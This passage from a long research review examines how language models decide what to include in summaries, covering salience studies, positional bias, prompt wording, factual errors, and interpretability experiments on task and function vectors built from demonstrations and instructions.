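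Even ten-word summaries of trials tended to cover the focus of the study and the condition being treated. The study's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. How often the abstracts discussed a topic did not explain this order. Only 26% of the trial abstracts discussed adverse effects, for example, but summaries of those abstracts consistently mentioned them.

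Each model also chose similar claims when it summarised the same document repeatedly. Across a model's five summaries of the same trial, agreement on which claims to include was about 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the other documents it was about 0.75. Models from the same developer did not reliably agree with each other more than models from different developers did.

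A model that represents salience should have stable priorities, but a shortcut, such as always copying the opening, can be just as stable. In the study, the models' ranking of the questions, averaged over all documents of one kind, correlated at 0.98 between runs, but the ranking from a baseline that selected content at random correlated at 0.92. Some questions probably have answers spread through much of the document, so almost any selection will cover them. The agreement on individual claims is better evidence that the models chose by some common standard.

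Trienes and colleagues asked 18 experts, including physicians for the trials, to rate the importance of each question to find out whether people share that standard. The table gives the correlations between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The model figures cover six of the 13 models, or four for meetings.

| Kind of document | Experts with each other | Model summaries with experts | Random selection with experts |
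|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Medical trials | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Related work | 0.26 | 0.23 to 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics discussions | 0.16 | 0.25 to 0.31 | 0.11 |

These correlations are rough because each row covers so few questions. For meetings, the models agreed with the experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other, while random selection did not. For trials, the models did no better than random selection, although the physicians agreed with each other fairly well. The models had little to leave out of the trial summaries, because the comparison used 200-word summaries and the abstracts averaged only 290 words. However, the shorter trial summaries matched the physicians about as weakly.

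The physicians gave statistical results the maximum rating of 5. They gave the study's recommendations a 2, because some of them thought readers should draw their own conclusions. On the same scale, statistical results had a prominence of 2.5 in the model summaries and recommendations had 4.6. A health journalist might make the same choice as the models, so a model can have a standard for what matters in a trial that differs from the physicians'. The ratings also record what the physicians thought a summary should contain, which may differ from what they would write.

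The team also asked the models to rate the questions directly, but these ratings were much less stable than the summaries. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.76 between runs, and those of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at only 0.20. The models' ratings correlated with their own summaries at between 0.12 (OLMo) and 0.56 (GPT-4o-mini). For statistical results in trials, the direct rating was 4, while the summaries implied 2.5.

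The mismatch gives some support to the view that models use separate skills for writing and judging. But the models wrote summaries of individual documents, whereas they rated the questions for a whole type of document. A model might recognise the key result in a particular trial and still be poor at rating how much results matter in general.

### Where the important material lies

Trial abstracts follow a conventional order, so an apparent preference for one kind of information could be a preference for one part of the text. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, looked for preferences for particular parts of the text in six models and ten collections of documents. They traced pairs of adjacent words from each summary back to the source. The models drew on the first fifth of the source far more than the human reference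 summaries did. Within the part of the source that fitted into the model's input, the models drew disproportionately on sentences from the first and last tenths. Base models had a stronger bias than instruction-tuned ones.

In a more controlled test, Ravaut and colleagues gave the models several documents, labelled one relevant and the rest irrelevant, and asked for a summary of the relevant one. They varied that document's position, and scores fell noticeably when it was neither first nor last. This is a serious failure for a model that is supposed to track what it is summarising, because only the document's position had changed.

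The researchers concluded that models largely ignore the middle of the input, but another of their experiments suggests otherwise. They took sets of five news articles and replaced the middle three with unrelated articles. The summaries then scored 78% to 90% of their original level, depending on the model, compared with 91% to 100% when the middle three were removed. Unrelated articles would have done no harm if the models had ignored the middle, so the models were evidently using it, though not always well.

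Newer models have less trouble finding information in the middle of their input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied its position. Across four languages, the gap between the best and worst positions averaged 8.0 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. The task was question answering, though, so the question specified what to find, whereas a summariser has to decide which parts of the text matter.

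Position still affects summaries of very long texts. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels, which averaged about 147,000 tokens, with summaries by nine models. The researchers used another language model to match each summary sentence to the chapters it described. On a scale from 0 for the start of a novel to 1 for the end, the average position was 0.54 for the Wikipedia summaries and 0.57 for those by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Despite the similar averages, the human summaries covered the novels fairly evenly, while most of the models concentrated on the final chapters, and larger models did so more.

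When Hicke and colleagues gave the nine models only the title and author, so that the summaries had to come from what the models had learned in training, the average position was 0.53, compared with 0.57 when the prompt contained the full text. The difference looks more like a bias towards recently read text, since the last chapter comes just before the request. If the models had simply treated endings as more important, which is defensible for a novel, both kinds of summary should have been affected. GPT-2's summaries also favoured later text in 2019. However, the summaries written from memory might have been more balanced because the models had learned from balanced summaries of the same books.

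Adding Wikipedia's guidelines for plot summaries to the full-text prompt changed the average only from 0.57 to 0.56. The guidelines might have had more effect if the models knew how to cover a novel evenly and only needed to be told what was wanted. However, such general guidelines are a weak test of this, and asking the models to give every part of the book equal space would have been a better one.

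### The wording of the request

A model that represents the task should respond to what a request means, and give much the same summary when only the wording changes. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested models on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they could do as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with sensible ones. If the meaning of an instruction matters as little in summarising, "please summarise this" might prompt a summary without the model understanding the request.

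Later studies differ on how much harmless rewording affects models. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that accuracy falls under paraphrase and suggests that models may rely on surface patterns. But a language model wrote the paraphrases, and some changed the meaning by adding or leaving out information. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They attribute much of the apparent sensitivity to crude scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if it uses a synonym.

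In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find instructions that improved performance on a task despite having nothing to do with it. For mathematics problems, the search rejected any instruction containing words such as "number" or "equation", leaving instructions about tone, ritual or persona. With the best of these, a Qwen model of 27 billion parameters averaged 73.2% on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 68.0% for prompts that another program had optimised for each test. On three other models, the irrelevant instructions scored slightly below the best conventional ones.

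These results do not mean that any phrase after an article would produce a summary. In the experiments by Batorski and colleagues, the prompt still contained the question, and a mathematics problem is enough to show what the task is. An article alone does not indicate that the task is to summarise it, so if the cue is also irrelevant, a base model will probably continue the article, as GPT-2 did without "TL;DR:".

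Some of the successful instructions did have meaning. In one test, the search looked for prompts on the theme of coming first. These prompts made models pick the first answer to multiple-choice questions more often than a direct order to do so did. The models were apparently responding to the theme, even though the instructions never mentioned answers.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two large Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model summarised 120 documents twice, once from a detailed prompt that set out what a good summary should contain and once from a single sentence asking for a summary. Human raters then compared the results with summaries written by people.

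| How often raters preferred the human summary | Detailed prompt | One-sentence request |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 71% | 75% |
| Faithfulness to the source | 68% | 74% |
| Coherence | 42% | 50% |

The detailed prompt helped a little on every measure, but the models kept most of their performance without it. They evidently did not need the prompt to explain what a summary is. This is consistent with both the selection view and the view that models have a task model, and is mainly evidence against the idea that success depends on particular wording. However, both prompts were ordinary requests. A harder test would be to ask models summarising a strike to include only what the losing side would regret.

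### Unsupported and distorted claims

Liu and colleagues' main evaluation used 1,820 documents, including Chinese novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, academic talks and European Union laws. Raters ranked the human summary above a given model's summary 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of document. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence.

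This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that a version of GPT-3 matched freelance writers, but they used single news articles, which are easier to summarise than a novel or a law. Liu and colleagues also held the models to a high human standard. They commissioned new summaries to rule out any that the models had seen in training. The writers had up to two hours for each one and could consult reference works, so a model's summary could fall short of theirs and still be sound.

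The team also measured factual accuracy with four automated methods, each of which splits a summary into claims and checks them against outside sources. Human summaries scored higher on average, by 0.04 to 0.13. These scores measure whether claims are true, not whether the source supports them, so a model is not marked down for adding a correct date that is not in the source. Checking claims only against the source penalises human writers who add useful background. When Liu and colleagues tried this, the human summaries scored below the models' average only on the scientific papers, where the instructions had invited explanations of technical terms.

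According to Liu and colleagues, the errors that models still make are often subtle: a changed quantity, a reversed cause and effect, or events in the wrong order. They are most common where a claim requires reasoning or combines several parts of the source. A summary with such errors has the right people, places and subject. We would expect these errors from a program that selects the right words without tracking how they relate, but a model that did track these relations could also make them when the reasoning became difficult.

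Having a model check its work can help distinguish a lack of knowledge from a lapse. If the model can detect an unsupported claim but misses it while writing, a second look should help. Liu and colleagues gave each model its draft and the source and told it to find and correct any errors. This reduced the share of comparisons that human summaries won on faithfulness from 68% to 64%. In a separate test, the models listed the most important claims and the evidence for them before writing, which reduced the human share from 68% to 65% on faithfulness and from 71% to 66% on informativeness.

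With only 120 documents, differences this small could be chance. If carelessness caused most of the shortfall, checking should have removed more of it. But a model may misread a document the same way when checking a draft as when writing it, so the small improvement does not rule out that the model has learned what it means for a document to support a claim.

Errors also depend on where the supporting text is in the input. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that summaries were less faithful to documents in the middle. Input length has a smaller effect. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), most models scored 0.04 to 0.06 lower on an automatic measure of factual consistency when summarising sets of news articles totalling over 2,500 words than when summarising sets under 1,200 words.

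Whether a source supports a claim doesn't depend on where the source appears. A model that is faithful to the first document but not the third may therefore have learned that claims need support, but apply this unevenly. Or it may be copying from the passages it attends to most, which would keep it faithful to those passages without any grasp of support. When Ravaut and colleagues moved the relevant document to the middle of the input, GPT-3.5's summaries remained coherent but became less informative and less faithful to the document, which is compatible with both explanations. To distinguish them, researchers would need to know whether a model's activations indicate that a claim lacks support as the model writes it.

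### Stating a rule and following it

A model can also explain a concept correctly and then misapply it, as *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) describes. Such a model might write that a summary should contain only the main points of a text, then fill its own summary with minor ones. Its definition would be poor evidence of a task model, because it could be repeating one of the many definitions in its training text.

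The salience study found almost the reverse problem, with models choosing content consistently but rating its importance unreliably. The *Beyond Prediction* experiment on artificial rules found a similar gap between models' answers and the rules they stated. When Liu and colleagues applied each model's stated rule to the cases it had classified, the rule gave the wrong answer for between 32% and 39% of those the model had got right.

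The researchers then examined which parts of the rules the models had recovered. Each case had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and only some of them mattered. No model ever named exactly the right set, and on average they listed between 6.6 and 7.5 attributes. They also tended to accept too many values for an attribute and to overstate how many conditions a case had to meet.

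When the models were told which attributes mattered, they could often correctly state rules that required a case to meet every condition, but almost never rules that required it to meet at least one. When they were also given the correct values, they stated at least 81% of these two kinds of rule correctly. They could assemble a rule from its parts but had trouble telling which parts belonged, since adding one wrong value for each attribute usually undid much of the improvement.

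Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help, but further training did. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state the rules behind sets of examples. After training, it stated 96% of new rules correctly, up from 0%, but its accuracy at classifying new cases fell from 64% to 50%, which is chance. When they trained it on both tasks together, it stated 97% of the rules and classified 98% of the cases correctly.

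The rules were artificial and exactly defined, whereas salience has no exact definition. Still, the experiment shows that a model can acquire either ability without the other. A model's failure to explain its choice of content is therefore weak evidence that it chose without a standard. Even when a model explains its choice well, that is weak evidence that it used the standard it describes.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026), which used probes on six models, reports that the models represent what a speaker intends more reliably than they act on it. Similarly, a model that leaves a trial's statistics out of a summary might represent them as important but fail to use that information when writing. It would produce the same summary if it represented them as important to physicians but imitated a journalist, or if it didn't represent them as important.

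## Task states formed from worked examples

Researchers have looked for task states in models' activations, mostly by prompting the models with demonstrations of tasks that have one-word answers, such as giving the opposite of a word. None of the experiments below involved summarising, though a few required answers of several words.

### Moving a task between prompts

Given a prompt that contains "hot → cold", "tall → short" and "early → late", followed by "clean →", a capable base model will usually continue with "dirty". It might do this by comparing "clean" with each pair. Or it might first compress the pairs into a state that represents "give the opposite", and then apply that state to "clean".

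Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested the second possibility. Applied to this example, their procedure has four steps:

1. Replace "clean" with a dummy word such as "slow", so that the state can't depend on the real question.
2. Run the model on the demonstrations and the dummy word, and save the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer. This activation is the task vector.
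3. Run the model on "clean →" with no demonstrations, and overwrite the arrow's activation in the same layer with the task vector.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and check whether the model answers "dirty".

They tested this on 18 tasks, including antonyms, translation and country capitals, with seven base models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the full demonstrations, but reached only 10% to 20% with neither demonstrations nor a vector.

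Hendel and colleagues also checked whether a model relies on this state when the demonstrations are still in the prompt. They gave a model examples of picking the last item in a list, but inserted the vector for picking the first. The model picked the first item 78% of the time. The state at the arrow can therefore override the examples in the prompt.

### Finding the heads that carry the task

A task vector is a whole activation, so it contains much besides the task. Researchers often average it over many prompts to remove some of this other information, as *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) went further and looked for the attention heads that bring the task information to the end of the prompt.

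They first recorded each head's average output over many prompts for a task. They then scrambled the demonstrations, as in "hot → short, tall → late, early → cold, clean →", which makes "dirty" less likely because the pairs no longer have a consistent relation. A head's score on this prompt is

score = p("dirty" | scrambled prompt, head set to its average antonym output) − p("dirty" | scrambled prompt)

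If setting one head's output to its average raised the probability of "dirty" from 0.05 to 0.20, that head would score 0.15. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's scores over many prompts and tasks. In GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten highest-scoring of its 448 heads. These heads attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations. The function vector for antonyms is the sum of the ten heads' average outputs on antonym prompts. Function vectors for other tasks use the same ten heads, with their outputs averaged over prompts for that task.

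The team added the vector to the activation at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and translation into French.

| | No demonstrations | Scrambled demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J alone | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-J with the average activation for the task | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-J with the function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |
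| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) alone | 8.2% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 with the function vector | 83.8% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly with ten ordinary demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given "When I think of the word [test word], it usually means", GPT-J produced the word's antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Even when the model was asked for a synonym, the vector raised the rate of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%. The French vector sometimes made GPT-J translate the rest of a sentence as well, although the demonstrations had contained only single words.

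Some function vectors can be combined by arithmetic, which bears on the view that prompts select and combine existing skills. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item, added the one for giving the first country's capital, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. GPT-J scored 60% with this vector, compared with 32% with ten demonstrations. But when the task was to give the antonym of the last word, it scored only 7% with a vector built the same way, compared with 25% with demonstrations. Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it may rely on complementary mechanisms. Summarising also involves selecting and transforming, but it selects by importance rather than by position in a list.

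### Decodable and transferable states

A model may represent which task a prompt contains without being ready to perform it. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in three pretrained Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, then repeated the main experiments on three Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion. Every demonstration, whatever the task, had "Q:" before the input and "A:" before the answer.

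At each of these tokens, the team trained a linear probe to identify which of 14 simple tasks the prompt contained. They also patched the token's activation into a prompt with no demonstrations to see whether the model would then perform the task.

After one complete demonstration, the probes identified the task almost perfectly at nearly every formatting token. The patches worked reliably only with activations from the colon just before the answer, and activations from the other tokens gave almost no correct answers on most tasks. So a probe can still read the task through the rest of the prompt, but the state that makes the model perform the task elsewhere appears mainly just before the answer.

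The probes remained accurate on nine list tasks, such as choosing the first item or reversing the whole list, whose prompts used the same kinds of words. This suggests that the probes were not relying only on vocabulary, which could have distinguished a prompt full of countries from one full of fruit.

The two kinds of state overlap. Probes trained on the other formatting tokens also worked at the final colon, perfectly for tasks with a single answer and 75% to 80% of the time for many of the list tasks. The team also restored some performance by patching the activation of the colon after "Q" onto the final colon instead of its own position. A decodable state may matter for performance, since Han et al. found in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that the quality of a model's task encoding predicts how well it performs with demonstrations.

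Li and colleagues also tested whether the transferable state improves with more demonstrations, up to 32. In the Gemma models, the state improved on 12 of the 14 tasks, roughly tracking the models' ordinary performance. The exceptions were two counting tasks, which asked how many of three words were colours or fruits. For "snake, gold, indigo", the answer is "two". More demonstrations made the models better at counting, but a vector taken after 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of that accuracy.

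Which tasks fail depends partly on the model. In Qwen3, four tasks fell below the same mark, including simple ones such as translating into French and choosing the first of five words. For counting, Li and colleagues suggest that the model must track intermediate results, which it may not store at one token, or that a single patch may not restart the process. Summarising may raise the same problem, because the writer must track what the summary has already covered.

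### Fading over longer outputs

Li and colleagues then gave the models tasks with longer answers. In some, the models had to perform one operation on a whole list, such as reversing it, or repeat the same task on three words. Others combined different tasks. For example, the correct answer to "upper, Greece, artists" was "lower, Athens, artistes", which consists of an antonym, a capital and a French translation.

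With a transplanted state, models often performed worse as the answer went on. The state supported the whole answer on some list operations and repeated tasks, but little beyond the first part on the combined tasks. For example, a model might give "lower" correctly and then fail to continue with "Athens".

The team found states for the later parts at the commas before them. Patching the final colon's activation onto a comma gave the right next word less than 1% of the time. Using the activation from the matching comma in a prompt with demonstrations raised this to between 20% and 46%, depending on the model, but accuracy fell almost to zero after that word. The models apparently form a state for each part shortly before producing it. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, likewise concluded that knowledge of a task is spread over several vectors for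 its parts.

This matters for summaries because they run to dozens or hundreds of tokens. If the state at "TL;DR:" supports only the first few words, the model has to form it again as it writes. Researchers who patch only at the cue would then underestimate what the model represents. In the proposed experiment on the Port Ellis ferry and fire, the patch might change which event the summary mentions first without affecting the next sentence. To detect a state that forms repeatedly, researchers would also need to examine activations within the summary, perhaps at the start of each sentence.

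Despite the fading, a model in ordinary use need not lose track of its task, because it can normally attend back to the demonstrations or the cue, and the words it has already written are further evidence of the task. In the experiment there were no demonstrations to attend to, and later tokens could use the transplanted state only in the layers above the patch. It is unclear which of these tasks summarising most resembles, because a summary is a single continuous text but each sentence may need a separate decision about what to include. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to natural language tasks without clear divisions.

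### The limits of a single vector

A single vector also cannot represent some tasks with short answers. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built two-way mappings by combining a task with its reverse. In one, the model must turn "a" into "A" but "B" into "b". The table shows accuracy for Pythia with 12 billion parameters, using task vectors taken from prompts with ten demonstrations. The last column shows the model's accuracy with one ordinary demonstration and no vector.

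| Kind of task | No vector or demonstrations | Task vector only | One demonstration only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and lists | 14% | 85% | 73% |
| Word forms and antonyms | 13% | 83% | 57% |
| Factual knowledge | 7% | 63% | 62% |
| Translation | 9% | 62% | 43% |
| Two-way mappings | 10% | 42% | 42% |

Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from all the demonstrations in the prompt. They derived this idea from simplified transformers trained on numerical problems, where each answer y is a matrix W times the input x. Such a model estimates W from its demonstrations, up to a scaling factor, as

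W = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

and answers a new question by calculating Wx. Each term is a matrix of rank one, meaning that its output is always a multiple of a single vector. Several terms together can represent a more complicated mapping. A task vector supplies only one blended input, a, and one blended output, b, so the model's estimate has a single term:

W = baᵀ, and therefore Wx = (a·x)b

A two-way mapping requires both Wx = y and Wy = x. If W has only one term, x and y must both be multiples of b, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice then gives c²x, which equals x only if c is 1 or −1. The only two-way mappings one vector can support are therefore copying, where y = x, and reversal, where y = −x.

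Results from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fit this prediction well. When the task was to switch the case of a letter, accuracy fell from 100% with ten demonstrations to 55% with a vector. The model produced the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. Accuracy on copying fell only from 100% to 98%, and accuracy on antonyms, which might correspond to reversal, fell from 83% to 73%.

Taken literally, however, the theory rules out something task vectors can do. If every answer were a multiple of the same vector b, a task vector could not produce different capitals for different countries. The vector must be triggering knowledge stored elsewhere in the model, and the simplified transformers have no such knowledge. Todd and colleagues' finding that function vectors have little effect when added in late layers also suggests this. Two-way mappings are also harder in general. For switching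 between English and French, the Llama model scored only 54% with ten demonstrations and 35% with a vector.

The task vector performed about as well as a single demonstration on factual knowledge and two-way mappings, but much better on word forms. This makes sense if a blend of ten examples is more informative than one example picked at random. The 2026 version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* accordingly describes task vectors as "representative demonstrations".

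A blend of past articles and summaries could not itself specify what matters in a new article. At most, it could trigger a procedure for finding out. Tests on negation suggest that such procedures may be harder to trigger with a vector. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, used sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". Vectors restored 80% to 90% of the models' performance with ten demonstrations when the task was to find the negating word, but between 0% and 50% when it was to find the words that the negation applied to.

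Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the longer answers may have been one cause. But the vectors also did worse in a version that asked only for the last word affected by "not", and in the longer versions the team kept adding the function vector as the model wrote. The poor results therefore can't be due only to the vector's effect fading over a long answer. Finding what "not" applies to depends on the sentence's structure, so it is closer to summarising than giving an antonym is.

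### Task, vocabulary or format

A sceptic could say that these vectors merely make certain kinds of words more likely. When Todd and colleagues applied the model's final step, which turns activations into word scores, directly to the vectors, the one for plurals gave plural nouns such as "cards" and "stocks", and the one for capitals gave "Moscow" and "Paris". Dong and colleagues' theory predicts this, because blending demonstrations also blends their answers. A summary vector might likewise carry only the style of a summary.

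However, making English adjectives more likely wouldn't make a model choose "dirty" after "clean" and "late" after "early". To test the objection, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that gave each original vector's top 100 words nearly the same scores as the original did. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48.2% with the original vector to 4.8% with the new one. For capitals, it fell only from 83.2% to 58.1%, so vocabulary explains much more of the effect on some tasks than on others.

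*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) extended this reply to 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Even vectors that gave over 90% accuracy produced an incoherent mixture of words when passed through the final step. Nadaf also wrote eight prompt templates for each task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "What is the antonym of X?" On the best tasks, vectors from one template worked almost as well on the others.

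Neither result fully answers the objection. All of Nadaf's templates name the task, so the vectors may only have strengthened a request already in the prompt. And a vector that looks incoherent in an early layer may still make particular words more likely in later layers. Yang et al. (2026) found in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* that later layers rotate early vectors towards directions that raise the scores of the relevant labels.

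The objection is stronger when it concerns format. Opiełka and colleagues, whose antonym vectors also promoted French words or opening brackets, compared the vectors' directions across prompts. In the larger Llama model, function vectors from the same type of prompt were nearly parallel, with an average similarity of 0.90 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, but vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were almost at right angles.

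They also ranked the attention heads by how consistently each represented a concept across formats. In that model, none of the top 20 heads on this measure was among the 20 that most affected the answers. The vectors that had favoured "sweet" whichever format they came from were built from the more consistent heads, but they had very little effect when the prompt contained no demonstrations. A task model would both affect the output and carry over between formats, but here the heads that did most of one were not those that did most of the other.

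### Comparing whole predictions

Accuracy is a crude way to judge a task vector, because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) proposes a stricter standard. A vector that captures what a model learned from its demonstrations should reproduce all the probabilities the model gives with those demonstrations, even where the model is uncertain or wrong.

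They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For an input x with possible labels c, it is

D(x) = Σ_c p(c | x, demonstrations) × log [p(c | x, demonstrations) / p(c | x, vector)]

and a vector's overall score is the average of D(x) over many inputs. Suppose the demonstrations lead a model to give a lukewarm film review a 70% chance of being positive. One vector gives 65% and another gives 95%. Both lead to the answer "positive", so accuracy can't distinguish them, but their divergences are about 0.006 and 0.32.

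Kwon and colleagues compared four ways of extracting vectors, including those of Hendel and Todd, on two models and four classification datasets. Vectors with lower divergence generally gave higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6. They then designed a method to reduce the divergence. It improved average accuracy by 9.2% over existing methods across eight datasets and five models.

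This method learns a linear mapping from the model's last-layer activation without demonstrations to the change that demonstrations would make. The vector it adds therefore depends on the question instead of being fixed for each task. The method's success suggests that a fixed vector leaves out some of what demonstrations contribute. But because the method fits a correction to the last layer, it could reproduce the right probabilities without using any state that the model itself relies on.

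Kwon and colleagues tested classification and some regression, but the same measure could apply to summaries. A researcher could compare the two sets of probabilities at each word of a summary, given the same preceding words. A steady rise in divergence would indicate that the vector's effect was fading. If the vector had captured only the style of a summary, the divergence should be small on phrases like "according to officials" and large on words like "ferry" or "fire".

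## Task states formed from a request in words

The request "please summarise this" names a task without giving an example of an article and its summary, so any task state a model forms from the request alone must depend on what it learned about such requests in training. Researchers have looked for these states using short tasks, most with one-word answers. None of the experiments on internal states described below used summarisation as a task.

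### Extracting a vector from an instruction

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of asking a model to do the same task. One prompt might list several countries with their capitals and end with "Egypt". Another might contain the instruction "Map a country to its capital city", followed by "Egypt". The two prompts have only "Egypt" in common. If both produced the same internal state, that state would probably represent the task rather than the form of the prompt.

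Davidson and colleagues adapted Todd and colleagues' method for extracting function vectors, which finds the most important attention heads by scrambling the demonstrations. An instruction contains no demonstrations to scramble, so the adapted version replaces each instruction with one of three kinds of unhelpful text: a string of tokens about as probable as the instruction, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task.

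Researchers built a vector from the top 20 attention heads for each of about 50 tasks and added it to the activations of a model that had received only the question. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50%. A model can therefore compress a request into a state that makes it perform the task without the request.

Adding both a vector from instructions and a vector from demonstrations usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from making the intervention stronger.

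### Different heads for the same task

Only 7 heads were in both the top 20 for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations in Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and only 4 in those with 8 billion. The larger models have 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share about 0.4 on average. An overlap of 4 is well above chance, but most of the top heads still differ. Individual heads also had smaller effects for instructions than for demonstrations, so instruction processing seems to be spread more widely through the model.

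Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using the heads they had found with one kind of prompt and the outputs those heads gave on the other. Both mixtures worked less well than matched vectors, but accuracy usually fell less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from demonstrations than the other way round. The heads that matter for instructions seem to play some part in learning from demonstrations, and a larger one than the heads that matter for demonstrations play in following instructions.

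These results are evidence against the idea that every kind of prompt produces the same task state. However, Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a common state that function vectors fail to capture.

### A state at the end of the instruction

Davidson and colleagues took their vectors from the end of the prompt, after the model had processed the question. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked earlier in the prompt, at the punctuation mark that ends the instruction. They tested OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on eight tasks. Four of the tasks came in pairs that shared the same questions and differed only in the instruction. In one pair, the model had to name an animal's typical colour or say whether it could fly. The other four tasks included counting objects and recognising sarcasm.

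The team ran a model on an instruction followed by a question, and saved the activation at the end of the instruction. They then ran the model on the question with only a filler token before it, and overwrote the filler's activation with the saved one. The right answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next words, most of all when they overwrote the activation at particular layers. The saved activation could not contain anything about the question because it came before it. The model had therefore formed a compact state for the task before it reached the question.

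Bigoulaeva and colleagues also tested whether the state persists when the instruction is reworded. They produced 200 rephrasings of each instruction and trained a linear probe to identify the task from the activations. The probe was over 98% accurate for every task, in both base and tuned models. This is weaker evidence than the patching, because most ways of asking for an animal's colour include the word "colour", and a probe could succeed by detecting such words.

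In both studies the instruction came before the material it applied to. If "please summarise this" comes before an article, the state at the end of the request can represent which task is being requested but not which parts of the article matter. It can represent both if the request comes after the article, and the end of the request is then also roughly the end of the prompt, where Davidson and colleagues took their vectors. A test of summarising would need to compare the two orders.

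### Patching two layers at once

Patching two layers together often helped more than the separate effects of patching each would suggest. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this property superadditive. They measured it mainly with the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. In invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Layers patched | Rank of the right answer | Reciprocal rank | Gain |
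|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20th | 0.05 | – |
| Layer 3 | 10th | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Layer 7 | 10th | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Layers 3 and 7 | 2nd | 0.50 | 0.45 |

If the effects simply added up, patching both layers would give a gain of 0.10. The gain in this example is more than four times as large. Layers 3 and 7 were in fact one of the best pairs for the question of whether an animal can fly.

The measure itself could produce some of this effect, because it gives so much weight to the top few places. If each patch independently halved the rank, the two together would move the answer from 20th to 5th, a gain of 0.15, which is more than the sum of the separate gains. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues found the same pattern in the models' raw scores for the right answer, to which this objection applies less.

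One plausible cause is that the model builds the state gradually, using more of the instruction at each layer. A patch at layer 3 alone leaves the later layers without the instruction, while a patch at layer 7 alone leaves the question's tokens with only a filler to use in the earlier layers. Patching both layers would supply more of what those tokens normally receive.

Because of superadditivity, experiments that patch one layer at a time may miss a state that is present. Li and colleagues tested states formed from demonstrations and found that only the colon just before the answer reliably transferred the task. They got the same result with function vectors. Some earlier tokens might also have transferred the task if the team had patched two layers together. Anyone running the experiment on the Port Ellis ferry and fire would also need to patch pairs of layers before concluding that the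 cue carries no information about which event matters.

### What instruction tuning changes

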